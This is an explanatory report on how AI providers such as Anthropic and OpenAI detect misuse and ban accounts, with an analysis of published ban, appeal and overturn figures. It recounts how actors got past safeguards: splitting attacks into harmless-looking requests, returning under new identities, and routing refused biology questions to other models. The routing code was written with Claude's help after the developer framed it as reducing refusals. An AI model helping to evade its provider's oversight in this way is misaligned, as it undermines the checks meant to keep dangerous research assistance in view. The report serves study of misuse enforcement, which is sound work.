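# Account Enforcement by AI Model Providers: Its Effect on Misuse and Its Cost to Independent Research

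## How providers detect abuse and cut off accounts

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to the AI models behind the chatbots Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Each company publishes a usage policy listing forbidden uses, which customers accept as part of their contract, and monitors its traffic for breaches. When a model refuses a request, the user can still try another. Account-level enforcement restricts users themselves, as the provider warns, suspends or bans the person or organisation behind the requests. This is meant to stop fraudsters, hackers and people planning violence, but it can also affect outside researchers, who look for flaws in a model by trying to make it misbehave. How much misuse the bans prevent and how much research they disrupt both depend on how providers identify the accounts to act against.

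### Grounds for a ban

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers harms ranging from weapons and malware to election disinformation. It applies to individuals and businesses, and to people who use Claude through a cloud company or someone else's app. A separate part on abuse of the platform itself forbids paying with stolen cards, opening a new account after a ban, lending an account to a banned person, reselling access without permission and collecting Claude's answers to train another model. It also forbids jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its restrictions) without Anthropic's prior authorisation.

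Some grounds for banning an account have little to do with harm. Anthropic bans accounts created from countries it does not support, as well as accounts that break its terms of service, which prohibit sharing a login (*Consumer Terms of Service*, 2025). Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* also lists use by under-18s as a reason for a ban. A banned account may therefore belong to someone who wrote ransomware, or to someone who was under 18 or signed up from an unsupported country.

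The other large providers have similar but less detailed rules. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025. All five prohibited platform abuse, often including breaching guardrails and evading bans.

Anthropic has also lowered its stated bar for cutting off users. In an older version of its policy, it reserved the right to do so if it learned that they had broken the rules, but under the current version it only has to suspect that they have.

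### From flag to ban

If a user asks a chatbot for a program that locks other people's files until they pay, the first safeguard to respond is usually a classifier, a model that scores requests or answers for signs of a forbidden use. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) says that Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude. Several can run at once, each checking for one kind of harm. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that OpenAI also uses blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known forbidden files.

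When a check flags a conversation, the provider can change the answer without acting against the account. Anthropic can insert extra instructions that steer Claude's reply, or stop the reply. OpenAI's *Safety checks* tells developers that the company can hold an answer back while it runs another check. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says that a user who sees a notice of an extra check has not necessarily broken any rule, and Anthropic says the same about users whose answers are blocked.

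Providers use an account's history to decide whether flagged activity warrants action. To find misuse that no single exchange reveals, Anthropic uses "hierarchical summarisation", in which software summarises each interaction and then analyses the summaries together for signs of misuse across the account. The company also compares activity, such as a sudden spike in use, with normal patterns. OpenAI sets thresholds for enforcement. If an organisation's requests to GPT-5 repeatedly score as high risk, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If such requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. OpenAI also restricts individual end users of GPT-5, currently for suspicious activity involving biology and chemistry.

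Providers also use milder measures. If an account sends many risky requests about hacking or biology, OpenAI may temporarily run extra checks on everything it sends, whatever the subject, in both ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

OpenAI's trained reviewers may read flagged material alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, pass the case up for closer review or find a violation. It is unclear how often this happens before a ban. In *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI promises human review and warnings before it suspends an individual end user for suspected hacking through its programming interface, but its outline of the seven-day GPT-5 process includes no reviewer. *Combating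 online child sexual exploitation & abuse* states that OpenAI's experts review material only when a classifier flags it. Material the classifier misses therefore doesn't reach them by that route, although user reports and providers' own investigations can uncover some of it.

A provider that decides to act can choose from several sanctions. Anthropic may warn a user, slow or limit their access, suspend them or end the relationship. OpenAI weighs the severity of the violation, any earlier violations and its legal duties. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* says the company "may" tell the user why it acted. Anthropic reserves the right to suspend a consumer's access at any time without notice.

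Notifying the police is a separate decision from banning an account and has a higher threshold. OpenAI investigates cases more deeply when they show signs of serious real-world harm, with help from mental health and behavioural experts on the difficult ones, and notifies law enforcement when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. Most bans, including bans for violence, stay between the company and the user, so OpenAI can ban someone it considers dangerous without telling anyone else. It follows a more fixed procedure for apparent child sexual abuse material, banning the account and reporting it to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such reports.

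Banned users can appeal. Anthropic asks them to log in with the banned account and fill out a form. If Anthropic has put an organisation on hold, a member can click a button to request a review. OpenAI asks users to follow the link in the ban email or fill in a web form with their user and organisation IDs. An appeal does not guarantee a careful review at either company. In one unconfirmed complaint on OpenAI's forum, *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter in the security industry describes losing an account after pasting in the résumés of people who test companies' defences by attacking them. The recruiter says OpenAI rejected the appeal with what appeared to be a form letter.

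The provider also looks for other accounts belonging to the same person. OpenAI may ban the user's other accounts and try to block new ones. Anthropic has advertised for staff to build signals that link accounts and identities (*Safeguards Analyst, Account Abuse*). Providers disable accounts, so a ban on a person works only as well as the provider can match that person to their accounts.

### Who loses access

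Blocking a request affects only one answer, while banning a personal account affects its owner and anyone who shares it. Other companies' software sends requests to a model through an interface called the API. The provider identifies that software by its API key, a secret string it also uses to determine whom to bill. Revoking the key cuts off every program that uses it, so if the key was stolen, the rightful owner loses access along with the thief. The owner can generally create another key unless the provider has acted against the whole organisation.

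An organisation may serve thousands of people through one API key, but the provider sees a single customer, so one abusive end user can put everyone's access at risk. Anthropic bases its API warnings on the amount of violating behaviour across a customer's entire account. OpenAI recommends that developers attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a scrambled code that stands for one end user. OpenAI can then block that code alone. If an organisation sends no such codes, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation over suspected hacking. Anthropic offers a similar option in its *API Safeguards Tools*.

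OpenAI cannot currently unblock one of these codes, so it cannot reverse a mistaken block. It also warns developers that a block works only if they stop the blocked person from registering again, which leaves part of the enforcement to them.

Under the rules in Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring*, Google's staff may ask a customer to explain flagged prompts, and a customer can lose access to Google Cloud services as well as the AI platform for severe or repeated abuse. In *Production Outage (5,000+ Users Impacted)*, the developer sanjay_kinta (2026) complained that an automated flag on a Gemini key took down a financial app with more than 5,000 users. Google has not confirmed this.

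### What the provider can see

In its own apps, a provider has the user's login, conversations and account history. Through the API, it sees what a customer's software sends but often doesn't know who typed it. When customers use a model through a cloud platform, another company sits between them and the provider. If a classifier flags suspected abuse, Google Cloud may store the prompts for up to 90 days so that staff can review them. Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default, and others can apply to opt out.

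Some customers want zero data retention, which means the provider does not store their requests and answers. OpenAI ordinarily keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may include the text of requests and answers. It leaves that text out for customers it has approved, according to OpenAI's *Your data*. It still keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, and it can withdraw the arrangement from a particular customer for a particular model after written notice.

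When a provider retains none of a customer's data, classifiers can still score each request, but the provider can't compare it with earlier requests or have a person review it afterwards. OpenAI acknowledges in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing checks for these customers judge each interaction individually. Someone could pass these checks by splitting an attack into forty harmless-looking coding questions.

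Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that the most sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, so detection requires stored data. Starting with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic has by default kept prompts and answers from its most capable models for at least 30 days, both on its own services and on cloud platforms, under the rules in its *Covered Models*. Google Cloud customers who want Fable 5 must agree to share this data with Anthropic. Amazon's cloud blocks requests to models that require storage if the customer has chosen zero retention, according to AWS's *Data retention*.

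Many regulated businesses found that hard to accept, and both companies have since worked on a compromise. The customer controls the storage or the encryption keys, and automated systems search the data for patterns over time. OpenAI receives the type and severity of an alert without the text behind it. Anthropic sends its flags to the customer, whose own staff investigate. This seems a good fit for a bank whose key has been stolen, but a worse one if the customer is the abuser, since the flag would go to the people it concerns. Until its system is ready, Anthropic is letting eligible customers use Fable models with zero retention, while its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems continue to run on all traffic.

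### Three effects of a ban

A ban can reduce misuse through incapacitation and deterrence, but displacement works against both. Incapacitation means the banned person cannot continue. For example, a fraudster who loses an account and has no other way in stops writing scam emails. Deterrence works on people who expect to get caught, such as a student who hears about bans and decides not to ask for malware. Displacement means the misuse moves elsewhere, as when a banned fraudster switches to a rival's model the same afternoon.

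A count of bans measures none of these. Anthropic reported banning 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, but that figure measures how often it acted, not what the people behind those accounts did next. The count can even rise when incapacitation fails, since one person who returns five times produces five bans, and it would fall to zero if deterrence were perfect.

The effect of a ban is the amount of misuse that would occur without it minus the amount that occurs with it. Both amounts have to include misuse through other accounts, with other providers, and by people who were never banned. Suppose a fraudster would have written 1,000 scam emails over the next month. After a ban, he writes 200 from a new account and 700 with a competitor's model, so the ban has prevented 100. If the provider fails to link the new account to him, the ban will appear from its records to have prevented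 all 1,000.

Nobody can directly observe how much misuse enforcement prevents, because the same person cannot be both banned and left alone. A provider could estimate it better by comparing users who just crossed an enforcement threshold with similar users who fell just short. This comparison would still miss misuse that moved to a competitor, and it would show little about deterrence, since both groups had already attempted misuse.

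### Why safety testing looks like abuse

To test whether a model will help with a cyberattack, a researcher has to ask it for that help. One refusal proves little, so she rewords the request, splits it into parts, tries known jailbreaks and perhaps automates the process to run hundreds of variations. Her account accumulates high-risk scores and near-identical forbidden requests, so it looks much like the account of an attacker trying to get past the model's refusals.

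A researcher's purpose distinguishes her from an attacker, but her traffic contains little reliable evidence of it. An attacker can easily write "this is for research" at the top of a prompt. OpenAI says that bad actors repeatedly probe safeguards and disguise threats as routine research. Reviewing a longer history helps providers catch patient attackers, but it may also make a thorough tester look more suspicious. OpenAI concedes that its cybersecurity checks may occasionally flag legitimate security research or defensive work.

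Providers' rules do not always distinguish independent research from misuse. Anthropic allows security testing of a computer system with the owner's permission, and it likewise forbids jailbreaking Claude without Anthropic's permission. An independent researcher who tests Claude's safeguards without asking has therefore broken the policy, whatever she meant to do with the results. A reviewer who correctly identifies her work as research could still uphold a ban on her account.

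## What providers' published counts show

Anthropic has published four half-yearly counts of the accounts it bans, the appeals it receives and the bans it overturns by restoring the account after an appeal. The percentages below come from those counts.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturns | Appeals as a share of bans | Overturns as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
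| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold, to about 63,000 a day. Appeals rose at about the same pace, but successful appeals rose 25-fold, so the share of appeals that succeeded went from about one in 30 to more than one in ten.

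### Estimating mistaken bans

Anthropic doesn't publish the number of mistaken bans, but the 2026 figures allow two simple estimates. If the 42,000 overturned bans were the only mistakes, about 0.4% of Anthropic's 11.4 million bans were wrong. If bans that were never appealed were wrong as often as those that were, the figure rises to 10.6%, or about 1.2 million bans. The second estimate is 29 times the first because only one ban in 29 was appealed.

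The 0.4% figure is accurate only if everyone whom Anthropic wrongly banned appealed and won. But about 11 million bans led to no appeal, and some of those users may have missed the email or decided that a free account wasn't worth the trouble. Others may have feared making things worse, since providers can penalize misuse of appeals. OpenAI, for example, warns that it may act against people who misuse its complaints process. If 1% of Anthropic's unappealed bans were mistakes, that would be 110,000 wrongful bans on top of the 42,000 it overturned. The true rate could also be below 0.4%, because Anthropic may have restored some accounts as a second chance, and some of the bans it overturned may date from 2025.

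The high figure assumes that the people who appeal are typical of everyone banned, which is unlikely. Someone running 10,000 fake accounts has little reason to file 10,000 appeals. Suppose that 10 million of the bans correctly removed such accounts and that none of those bans were appealed. If Anthropic was wrong about 10.6% of the other 1.4 million, it made about 148,000 mistakes, or 1.3% of all bans. That isn't an estimate either, because nobody outside the company knows how many of the accounts were fake. The true error rate could also be higher than 10.6%, because Anthropic judges the appeals itself and may uphold a mistaken ban.

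Both calculations also leave out harmless users who did break a rule, such as people in unsupported countries and researchers who test Claude's safeguards without permission, because upholding their bans would not be an error by Anthropic's own standards.

Anthropic doesn't explain why the overturn rate rose from 3.3% to 10.6%. Its bans may have become less accurate, its reviewers may have become more lenient, or more of the bans may have been easy to disprove, as when an adult banned as a suspected minor sends in an ID.

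Social networks and online shops reverse a far larger share of the decisions that users appeal. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed to them directly. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard calculated a rate of 39.1% for the second half of 2025 among the very large platforms that disclosed outcomes, ranging from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the clothing seller SHEIN. Anthropic's 10.6% is close to YouTube's rate, but the comparison means little because most of these platforms rule on posts, videos and product listings as well as accounts, and because a low rate can come from either accurate decisions or reviewers who rarely change their minds.

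Europeans who lose an appeal to a platform can take the dispute to an outside body. Maynard found that platforms lost 85.5% of the 7,770 cases these bodies decided in that half-year, but only about one user goes that far for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decide, and their cases may be unusually strong. The reviewers may also lack evidence. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) says that in the vast majority of disputes over suspended accounts, platforms were unable or unwilling to hand over the content the centre needed to check their decision.

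### OpenAI's mistaken suspensions of June 2026

Some mistakes may never show up in appeal figures because the provider finds and corrects them itself. In June 2026 OpenAI announced on its status page that "an issue" had caused it to suspend some users' accounts incorrectly. Pingoru's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) reproduces the dated updates. OpenAI began investigating users' trouble with logins and Codex at 13:26 UTC on 5 June and identified the mistaken suspensions about two hours later. It declared the problem resolved at 16:09, but that evening it reported finding more affected users. It closed the incident at 06:16 the next morning, almost 17 hours after it began investigating, and said it had restored the accounts and emailed their owners.

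OpenAI did not give the number of accounts or the cause. A provider that counts only successful appeals leaves out people whose accounts it restored without an appeal. A single fault can also cause many wrongful suspensions at once, and an error rate averaged over six months could hide a one-day spike.

### Why Anthropic's bans rose eightfold

Anthropic gives no explanation for the rise and doesn't break the total down by reason. Several things could have contributed.

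*Anthropic's Claude Sees Record Subscriber Growth* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that the analysis firm Indagari examined card payments by about 28 million American consumers and found that Claude's paid subscribers had more than doubled in 2026, growing fastest between January and February. If bans had also only doubled, the total would have been about 2.9 million. But the number of paying Americans is a poor guide to the number of free accounts, which are the cheapest to abuse in bulk. Bans also do not simply follow the number of users, since they fell by 37% between the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, when Claude was almost certainly growing.

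A small number of people running networks of fake accounts could have added millions of bans, but the best-known case is far too small to explain the rise by itself. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of illicit distillation, which means covertly collecting Claude's answers to train their own models. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026) reports that they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is about 0.2% of the half-year's bans. Fraudsters who sign up again after every ban would raise the total faster.

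Anthropic may also have enforced its region rules more strictly. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026) reports that users complained in October 2026, after the period these counts cover, that Anthropic had blocked them once they verified their identity with Russian documents. If similar checks caught many people in the first half of the year, bans would have risen without any rise in harmful use.

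Anthropic may also have changed what it counts. Its reports on late 2024 and early 2025 named only violations of its Usage Policy as grounds for action. The report on late 2025 added violations of its consumer terms, its commercial terms and its policy on supported regions. Anthropic may have begun to count more kinds of ban, or only described them more fully. A change in counting could help explain why the total doubled from 690,000 to 1.45 million in that report, but it cannot by itself explain the much larger jump that followed.

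It is also unclear how Anthropic counts a ban on an organisation. *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, an April 2026 forum post by alpinisme, describes how about 70 colleagues at an agricultural technology company received emails saying that Anthropic had suspended their accounts. They first took these for individual bans, then worked out that Anthropic had suspended the whole organisation. Anthropic might count that as one ban or as about 70. It has changed the unit of another figure in the same reports: it counted the child-abuse material it sends to NCMEC in "pieces of content" for late 2025 and in "reports" for early 2026. There is no sign that it did the same with bans, but an outsider could not tell without a definition.

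Anthropic disclosed more in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. It estimated that customers who broke its rules had brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). The estimate covers what these customers paid for before Anthropic limited or ended their access, so some had used Claude heavily by then. It doesn't separate dangerous uses from breaches such as reselling access, and it leaves out anyone Anthropic hasn't yet caught.

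In the same filing, Anthropic said that it had expanded its detection and enforcement in August and September, which is too late to explain the 11.4 million but could raise the next count. It also acknowledged that violations take time to find and that some users may return through replacement accounts. On 12 November 2026, Anthropic began applying the lower bar of suspicion in its Usage Policy, so the count for the second half of the year will include bans made under two standards, which will also make it harder to compare with earlier counts.

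### What the European reports add

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online services to report how they moderate content. According to the European Commission, the reports must include the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation. If that error rate covered account bans, it would be a better measure of mistaken bans than any count of appeals.

In its report for 2024, OpenAI describes software that tracks each account's violations, sends warnings and may close the account if the user keeps breaking the rules. The software could therefore make the final decision to close an account, but trained staff typically reviewed the individual violations that could lead to a closure. A person also reviewed each appeal.

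Under the heading of accuracy, OpenAI says experts regularly check its reviewers' work. It also says a new version of its moderation model scored 42% better on an internal test of how well it finds forbidden material without flagging permitted material. OpenAI mentions that model in connection with GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT that users build and share. It gives no error rate for closed accounts, and the test score doesn't measure how many people lost their accounts by mistake.

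OpenAI publishes its DSA counts in spreadsheets that follow the Commission's standard format, and some of the categories are misleading. OpenAI explains in its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* that it files warnings under suspensions of service. It also counts every action separately, even when several concern the same piece of content. If OpenAI warned a user, then later removed an image he had shared and closed his account, the spreadsheet would show three actions, with the warning listed as a suspension even though it never interrupted his access. Adding up the actions would therefore overstate the number of Europeans banned.

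The reports also cover only part of each company's business. OpenAI's covers ChatGPT, its search function, GPTs, a developer forum and the video generator Sora 1, all within the EU. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers May to December 2025 and only the Claude.ai features that fall under the law. Anthropic adds that the standard format doesn't always suit such a service. Neither company lists its API among the services covered, so readers can learn little from the reports about bans on developers and businesses that build on the models.

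OpenAI will soon have to disclose more, because the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). ChatGPT is the first generative AI service in this category. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, gives January 2027 as the deadline for compliance. Services in the category must undergo yearly independent audits, which could test OpenAI's claims about accuracy, although the law doesn't specifically require auditors to recheck a sample of bans.

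Anthropic is unlikely to face the same duties soon. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and Anthropic said its average for the six months to October 2025 was well below that. ChatGPT's search function averaged about 185.6 million in the six months to September 2026, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

### What other providers disclose

For the first half of 2026, OpenAI's disclosure page, *Trust & transparency*, shows 794 government requests for user data and 126,597 reports to NCMEC, but no totals for bans, appeals or overturns to compare with Anthropic's worldwide totals. Since OpenAI bans users over apparent child sexual abuse material, those reports alone suggest that it closed a large number of accounts. OpenAI sent NCMEC more than eight times as many reports as Anthropic, which sent 15,079 in the same period, so the missing ban total does not indicate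 that OpenAI has less abuse to deal with.

Google, Meta and xAI are harder to compare because they, or companies tied to them, also run search engines or social networks. Meta's DSA figures cover Facebook and Instagram, where a ban is different from a ban on using an AI model. X's *DSA Transparency Report* describes how X, the social network linked to xAI, acts against posts and accounts that break its own rules. Bans on X for offenses such as harassment don't show how often xAI cuts people off for misusing its chatbot, Grok. Google's *EU DSA Report* for early 2025 gives figures on government orders for services classed as very large platforms or search engines, and Gemini was not one of them.

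### Figures that would be more informative

A breakdown by reason would probably be the easiest figure to add, since a provider needs a reason to close an account. It would separate attempts at serious harm from fraud, use from unsupported regions and under-age use. Without it, the 11.4 million could include ten thousand people who tried to hurt someone, or a million. The provider should also say whether it counts accounts, people or organisations, and how many accounts it closed at sign-up, before the user had sent a prompt.

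To show whether bans keep people out, a provider could report how many banned users it catches returning within a set period, such as 90 days. If it catches 20 out of 100, the true number is probably higher, because the people best at hiding aren't counted. A fall from 20 to 10 might mean that fewer people returned or that more went undetected. The provider would therefore also need to explain how it links new accounts to old ones, in enough detail for outsiders to judge the method but not enough to help people evade it.

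The time between a user's first violation and the ban matters just as much. Banning a fraudster after three scam emails prevents far more harm than banning one after 3,000, but each ban adds one to the total. The DSA reports include median times for acting on complaints, but these are measured from the complaint, which may come long after the misuse began. OpenAI also calculates some of these medians without weighting them by volume, so a type of violation with two reports can count as much as one with 2,000.

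An audit could estimate how often bans are wrong without guessing about people who never appeal. Independent reviewers could draw 2,000 accounts at random from all those banned and judge each case afresh. If they found that 5% of these bans were wrong, the true rate for all bans would probably lie between 4% and 6%. They would need a separate sample for each major reason for banning, because fake accounts can number in the millions and a single sample might include very few of the rarer bans for suspected hacking, where researchers are most at risk. They would also need the conversations themselves, which social media platforms have mostly failed to give Appeals Centre Europe and which an AI provider may not have stored. To find out how many abusers the provider misses, they would have to examine a sample of the accounts it left open.

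## What threat-intelligence reports show about banned actors

Threat-intelligence reports add some detail to the counts by describing particular groups that companies' investigators have caught, such as spies, scammers and propagandists. These cases show several ways a ban can fail or come too late, and in some of them the ban probably helped. They can't show how often each outcome happens, because the companies pick the cases and rarely follow an actor after the ban.

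### How companies choose their cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers a few dozen operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says it picked the "most notable and novel" activity, which isn't typical of misuse. OpenAI is also selective. It reported on just over 40 networks in 20 months, according to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Anthropic alone banned more than two million accounts in 2025, so these reports leave out nearly everyone who loses an account.

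Threat-intelligence reports probably make bans look weaker than they are, because the reports lean towards state agencies and organised criminals, who have the money and the motive to come back. Bans are likely to work best on people who ask for a simple virus, lose the account and give up, but their cases are less interesting to write up. The choice of cases can also make companies look better at catching misuse than they are, since they can't write about people they never caught.

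An investigation may begin with a flagged conversation or an outside tip. Investigators also search the internet for text or images that match the model's output, but they often can't tell how much harm followed. Anthropic can watch propagandists prepare a campaign, but it can't see what happens to the material once it leaves Claude. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Cambodian romance scam that seemed to be dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day. Those figures come from what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, and OpenAI couldn't verify them.

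Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on cases of Gemini misuse and on the work of Mandiant, a Google business that investigates break-ins at other organisations. Google can therefore find an attack from the victim's side, even if the attacker used another company's model.

The word "disrupted" can suggest more than a company knows. In its weapons cases, Anthropic uses the word to mean that the company banned every account it could link to the actor, "which shut down the whole operation". The bans would have done that only if the actor had no other accounts and couldn't continue without Claude. At least one of the weapons cases doesn't fit Anthropic's definition.

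### The study of 832 banned accounts

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers a larger group, 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic's researchers used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques, to classify what each account had done.

Anthropic found that people had used 560 of the banned accounts (67.3%) to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware. They had used only 54 (6.5%) to move through a network they had already broken into. Over the year, activity shifted from getting into systems towards working inside them.

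Anthropic also scored how dangerous each actor was, rating 33% as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56% in the second six. The number of techniques an actor used was a poor guide to their skill, because the least skilled used about 16 and the most skilled about 20. The most dangerous actors stood out because they had built systems that let the model carry out several stages of an attack with little human help. Anthropic gave its maximum score of 100 to a state-sponsored spying operation that used no more techniques than many medium-risk actors.

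The rise from 33% to 56% is hard to interpret because everyone in the sample had been caught. Suppose that 1,000 amateurs and 1,000 serious attackers used Claude in each half of the year. If Anthropic caught 200 amateurs and 100 serious attackers in the first half, serious attackers would make up a third of its sample. If it then got better at spotting serious attackers, and caught 255 of them and 200 amateurs in the second half, their share would rise to 56% even though the attackers hadn't changed.

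Successful deterrence could also raise the share of serious attackers. If news of bans scared off most amateurs, and Anthropic then caught 79 amateurs and 100 serious attackers, the serious share would again be 56%. The rise could therefore mean that attackers were becoming more dangerous, that detection was improving, or that the least committed people were giving up.

Anthropic also chose accounts with enough detail to assess the attacker's techniques rather than sampling at random, and someone who lets a model run an attack for days leaves far more detail than someone who asks for one script. A real increase in danger is still plausible because models became much better at long tasks that year, but its size is uncertain. The study can't show whether the bans worked, because it covers only what people did before Anthropic banned them.

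### What actors had gained before the ban

Anthropic rarely gives the dates of both the first misuse and the ban, but some cases include enough detail to estimate how far the actor had got before the ban.

In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account used to build a commercial system for profiling social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf, while the system was still at a pilot stage. Anthropic linked the system to a surveillance company. The later stages of that company's product reportedly include breaking into people's devices, but Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used those stages against real targets.

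Other bans came after much of the damage had been done. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state media outlet, used Claude to produce articles and spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president before the parliamentary election of 28 September 2025. Anthropic's report covers operations it disrupted from December onwards, so the ban apparently came at least two months after the vote. In another case, a Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 fictional people on dating apps it advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, these characters talked to at least 25,000 users.

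Hackers can finish an attack even sooner. Anthropic reports that criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A provider that reviewed the account the next morning would be too late to help that victim but might still protect later ones.

Sometimes a banned actor has already used the model to build something that works without it. A consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to engineer a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards across the country's three mobile networks, and the consultant removed the warrant requirement from the part that writes dossiers on people. It runs on the agency's own premises with local AI models. Anthropic acknowledges that its ban interrupted the consultant's design work but did not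 affect the finished product.

A cell of weapons engineers in northern Yemen had also made itself less dependent on Claude. The cell was working on a guided rocket and two kinds of missile, one with a stated target range of more than 2,000 kilometres. It ran several copies of Claude at once in place of a software team, giving each a different role. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests, but others got through. The engineers test-fired a rocket, and when the test apparently failed, they returned to Claude within hours to ask why.

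Anthropic has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon. But by the time of the ban, the engineers had built an offline simulation toolkit that they could use without Claude or standard commercial engineering software. They kept the toolkit and any code they had saved, but they could no longer get Claude's help when a test failed, which may have been a serious loss.

### The biological cases

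The fullest account of what happened after a ban concerns a platform for virologists. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. Gain-of-function research alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties, which can contribute to vaccines but can also make a virus more dangerous. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute, so Anthropic investigated further, even though its classifier seemed to have blocked every exchange about the project.

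The investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform disguised its location and used a service with zero data retention, which hid what its customers were asking. Its developers also used Claude through accounts without zero data retention, where they discussed how Claude's refusals bothered their customers. They had already built a fallback that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse.

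In May, Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform. It also worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed the traffic, and informed government authorities and the other AI companies affected. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was developing the platform with Claude again, using consumer subscriptions under new identities. The scientists continued to reach Claude through companies that had zero-retention arrangements.

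The developer then changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models instead of Claude. Claude wrote much of the code for this change because the developer presented it as a way to reduce excessive refusals. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude helped edit its written results. Anthropic says it is still banning accounts connected with the platform as it finds them.

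This ban seems to have interrupted the operator for only a few days. It may not have caused the move to other models, since the platform was already sending them the requests that Claude refused. The later change also reduced what Anthropic could learn, because its classifiers can't flag questions that go straight to a competitor. Anthropic doesn't say whether rebuilding the platform was expensive or whether any of the scientists stopped using it, so the ban may have had more effect than the quick return suggests.

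In a second case, restrictions on the models seem to have mattered more than the ban. A researcher in an unsupported region spent several weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals, exchanging thousands of messages with it. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block such high-risk work, so the researcher used only two of its weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic examined the messages and estimated that Claude had mainly given clerical help with analysing data and designing studies, and that a stronger model would have helped substantially more. If that is right, the classifiers limited the harm during the weeks before the ban.

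Those classifiers didn't stop a third researcher, who used the much stronger Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The project was about how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, disable the body's defences. The classifier let the application through because it focused on weakening a virus. The researcher was one of more than a dozen unrelated customers of a reseller, and the account had links to a banned network of fake accounts. Banning the account could cut off the reseller's customers, but the researcher already had the finished application.

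The last two cases involved toxins. One researcher built a collection of venom molecules, and a system for improving on them, to develop painkillers and other medicines. The collection also included molecules that cause paralysis. The other researcher redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to describe some of the toxins and viral proteins vaguely in progress reports. The classifier let most of this work through because Anthropic designed it to keep novices from making known biological weapons. Anthropic banned these accounts in May 2026 for using Claude from unsupported regions.

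Anthropic describes the people in all five cases as working scientists and does not claim they intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries because identifying them could put them at risk. The cases are evidence that scientists doing potentially dangerous research get around Anthropic's restrictions, but not that anyone was making a weapon.

Threat-intelligence reports also show how much legitimate research a broad ban could affect. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. It concluded that a classifier can't reliably identify a scientist's intentions, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through trusted-access programmes for vetted users.

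### Banned actors who came back

OpenAI has found banned groups returning to ChatGPT. In October 2024 it exposed "Stop News", a Russian operation that posted propaganda on websites posing as news outlets in Africa and Britain. A year later OpenAI reported that it had banned more of the operation's accounts. By then the group was using ChatGPT to make far fewer images and more scripts for short videos, and it apparently produced the videos with other companies' AI tools. Its audience remained small. The main X account for its Africa-focused site had 172 followers in August 2025, and none of the account's posts had more than four retweets.

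OpenAI says that large scam centres very often try to start again after a disruption, with changes that may help them avoid detection. It does not say how many succeed or how long that takes.

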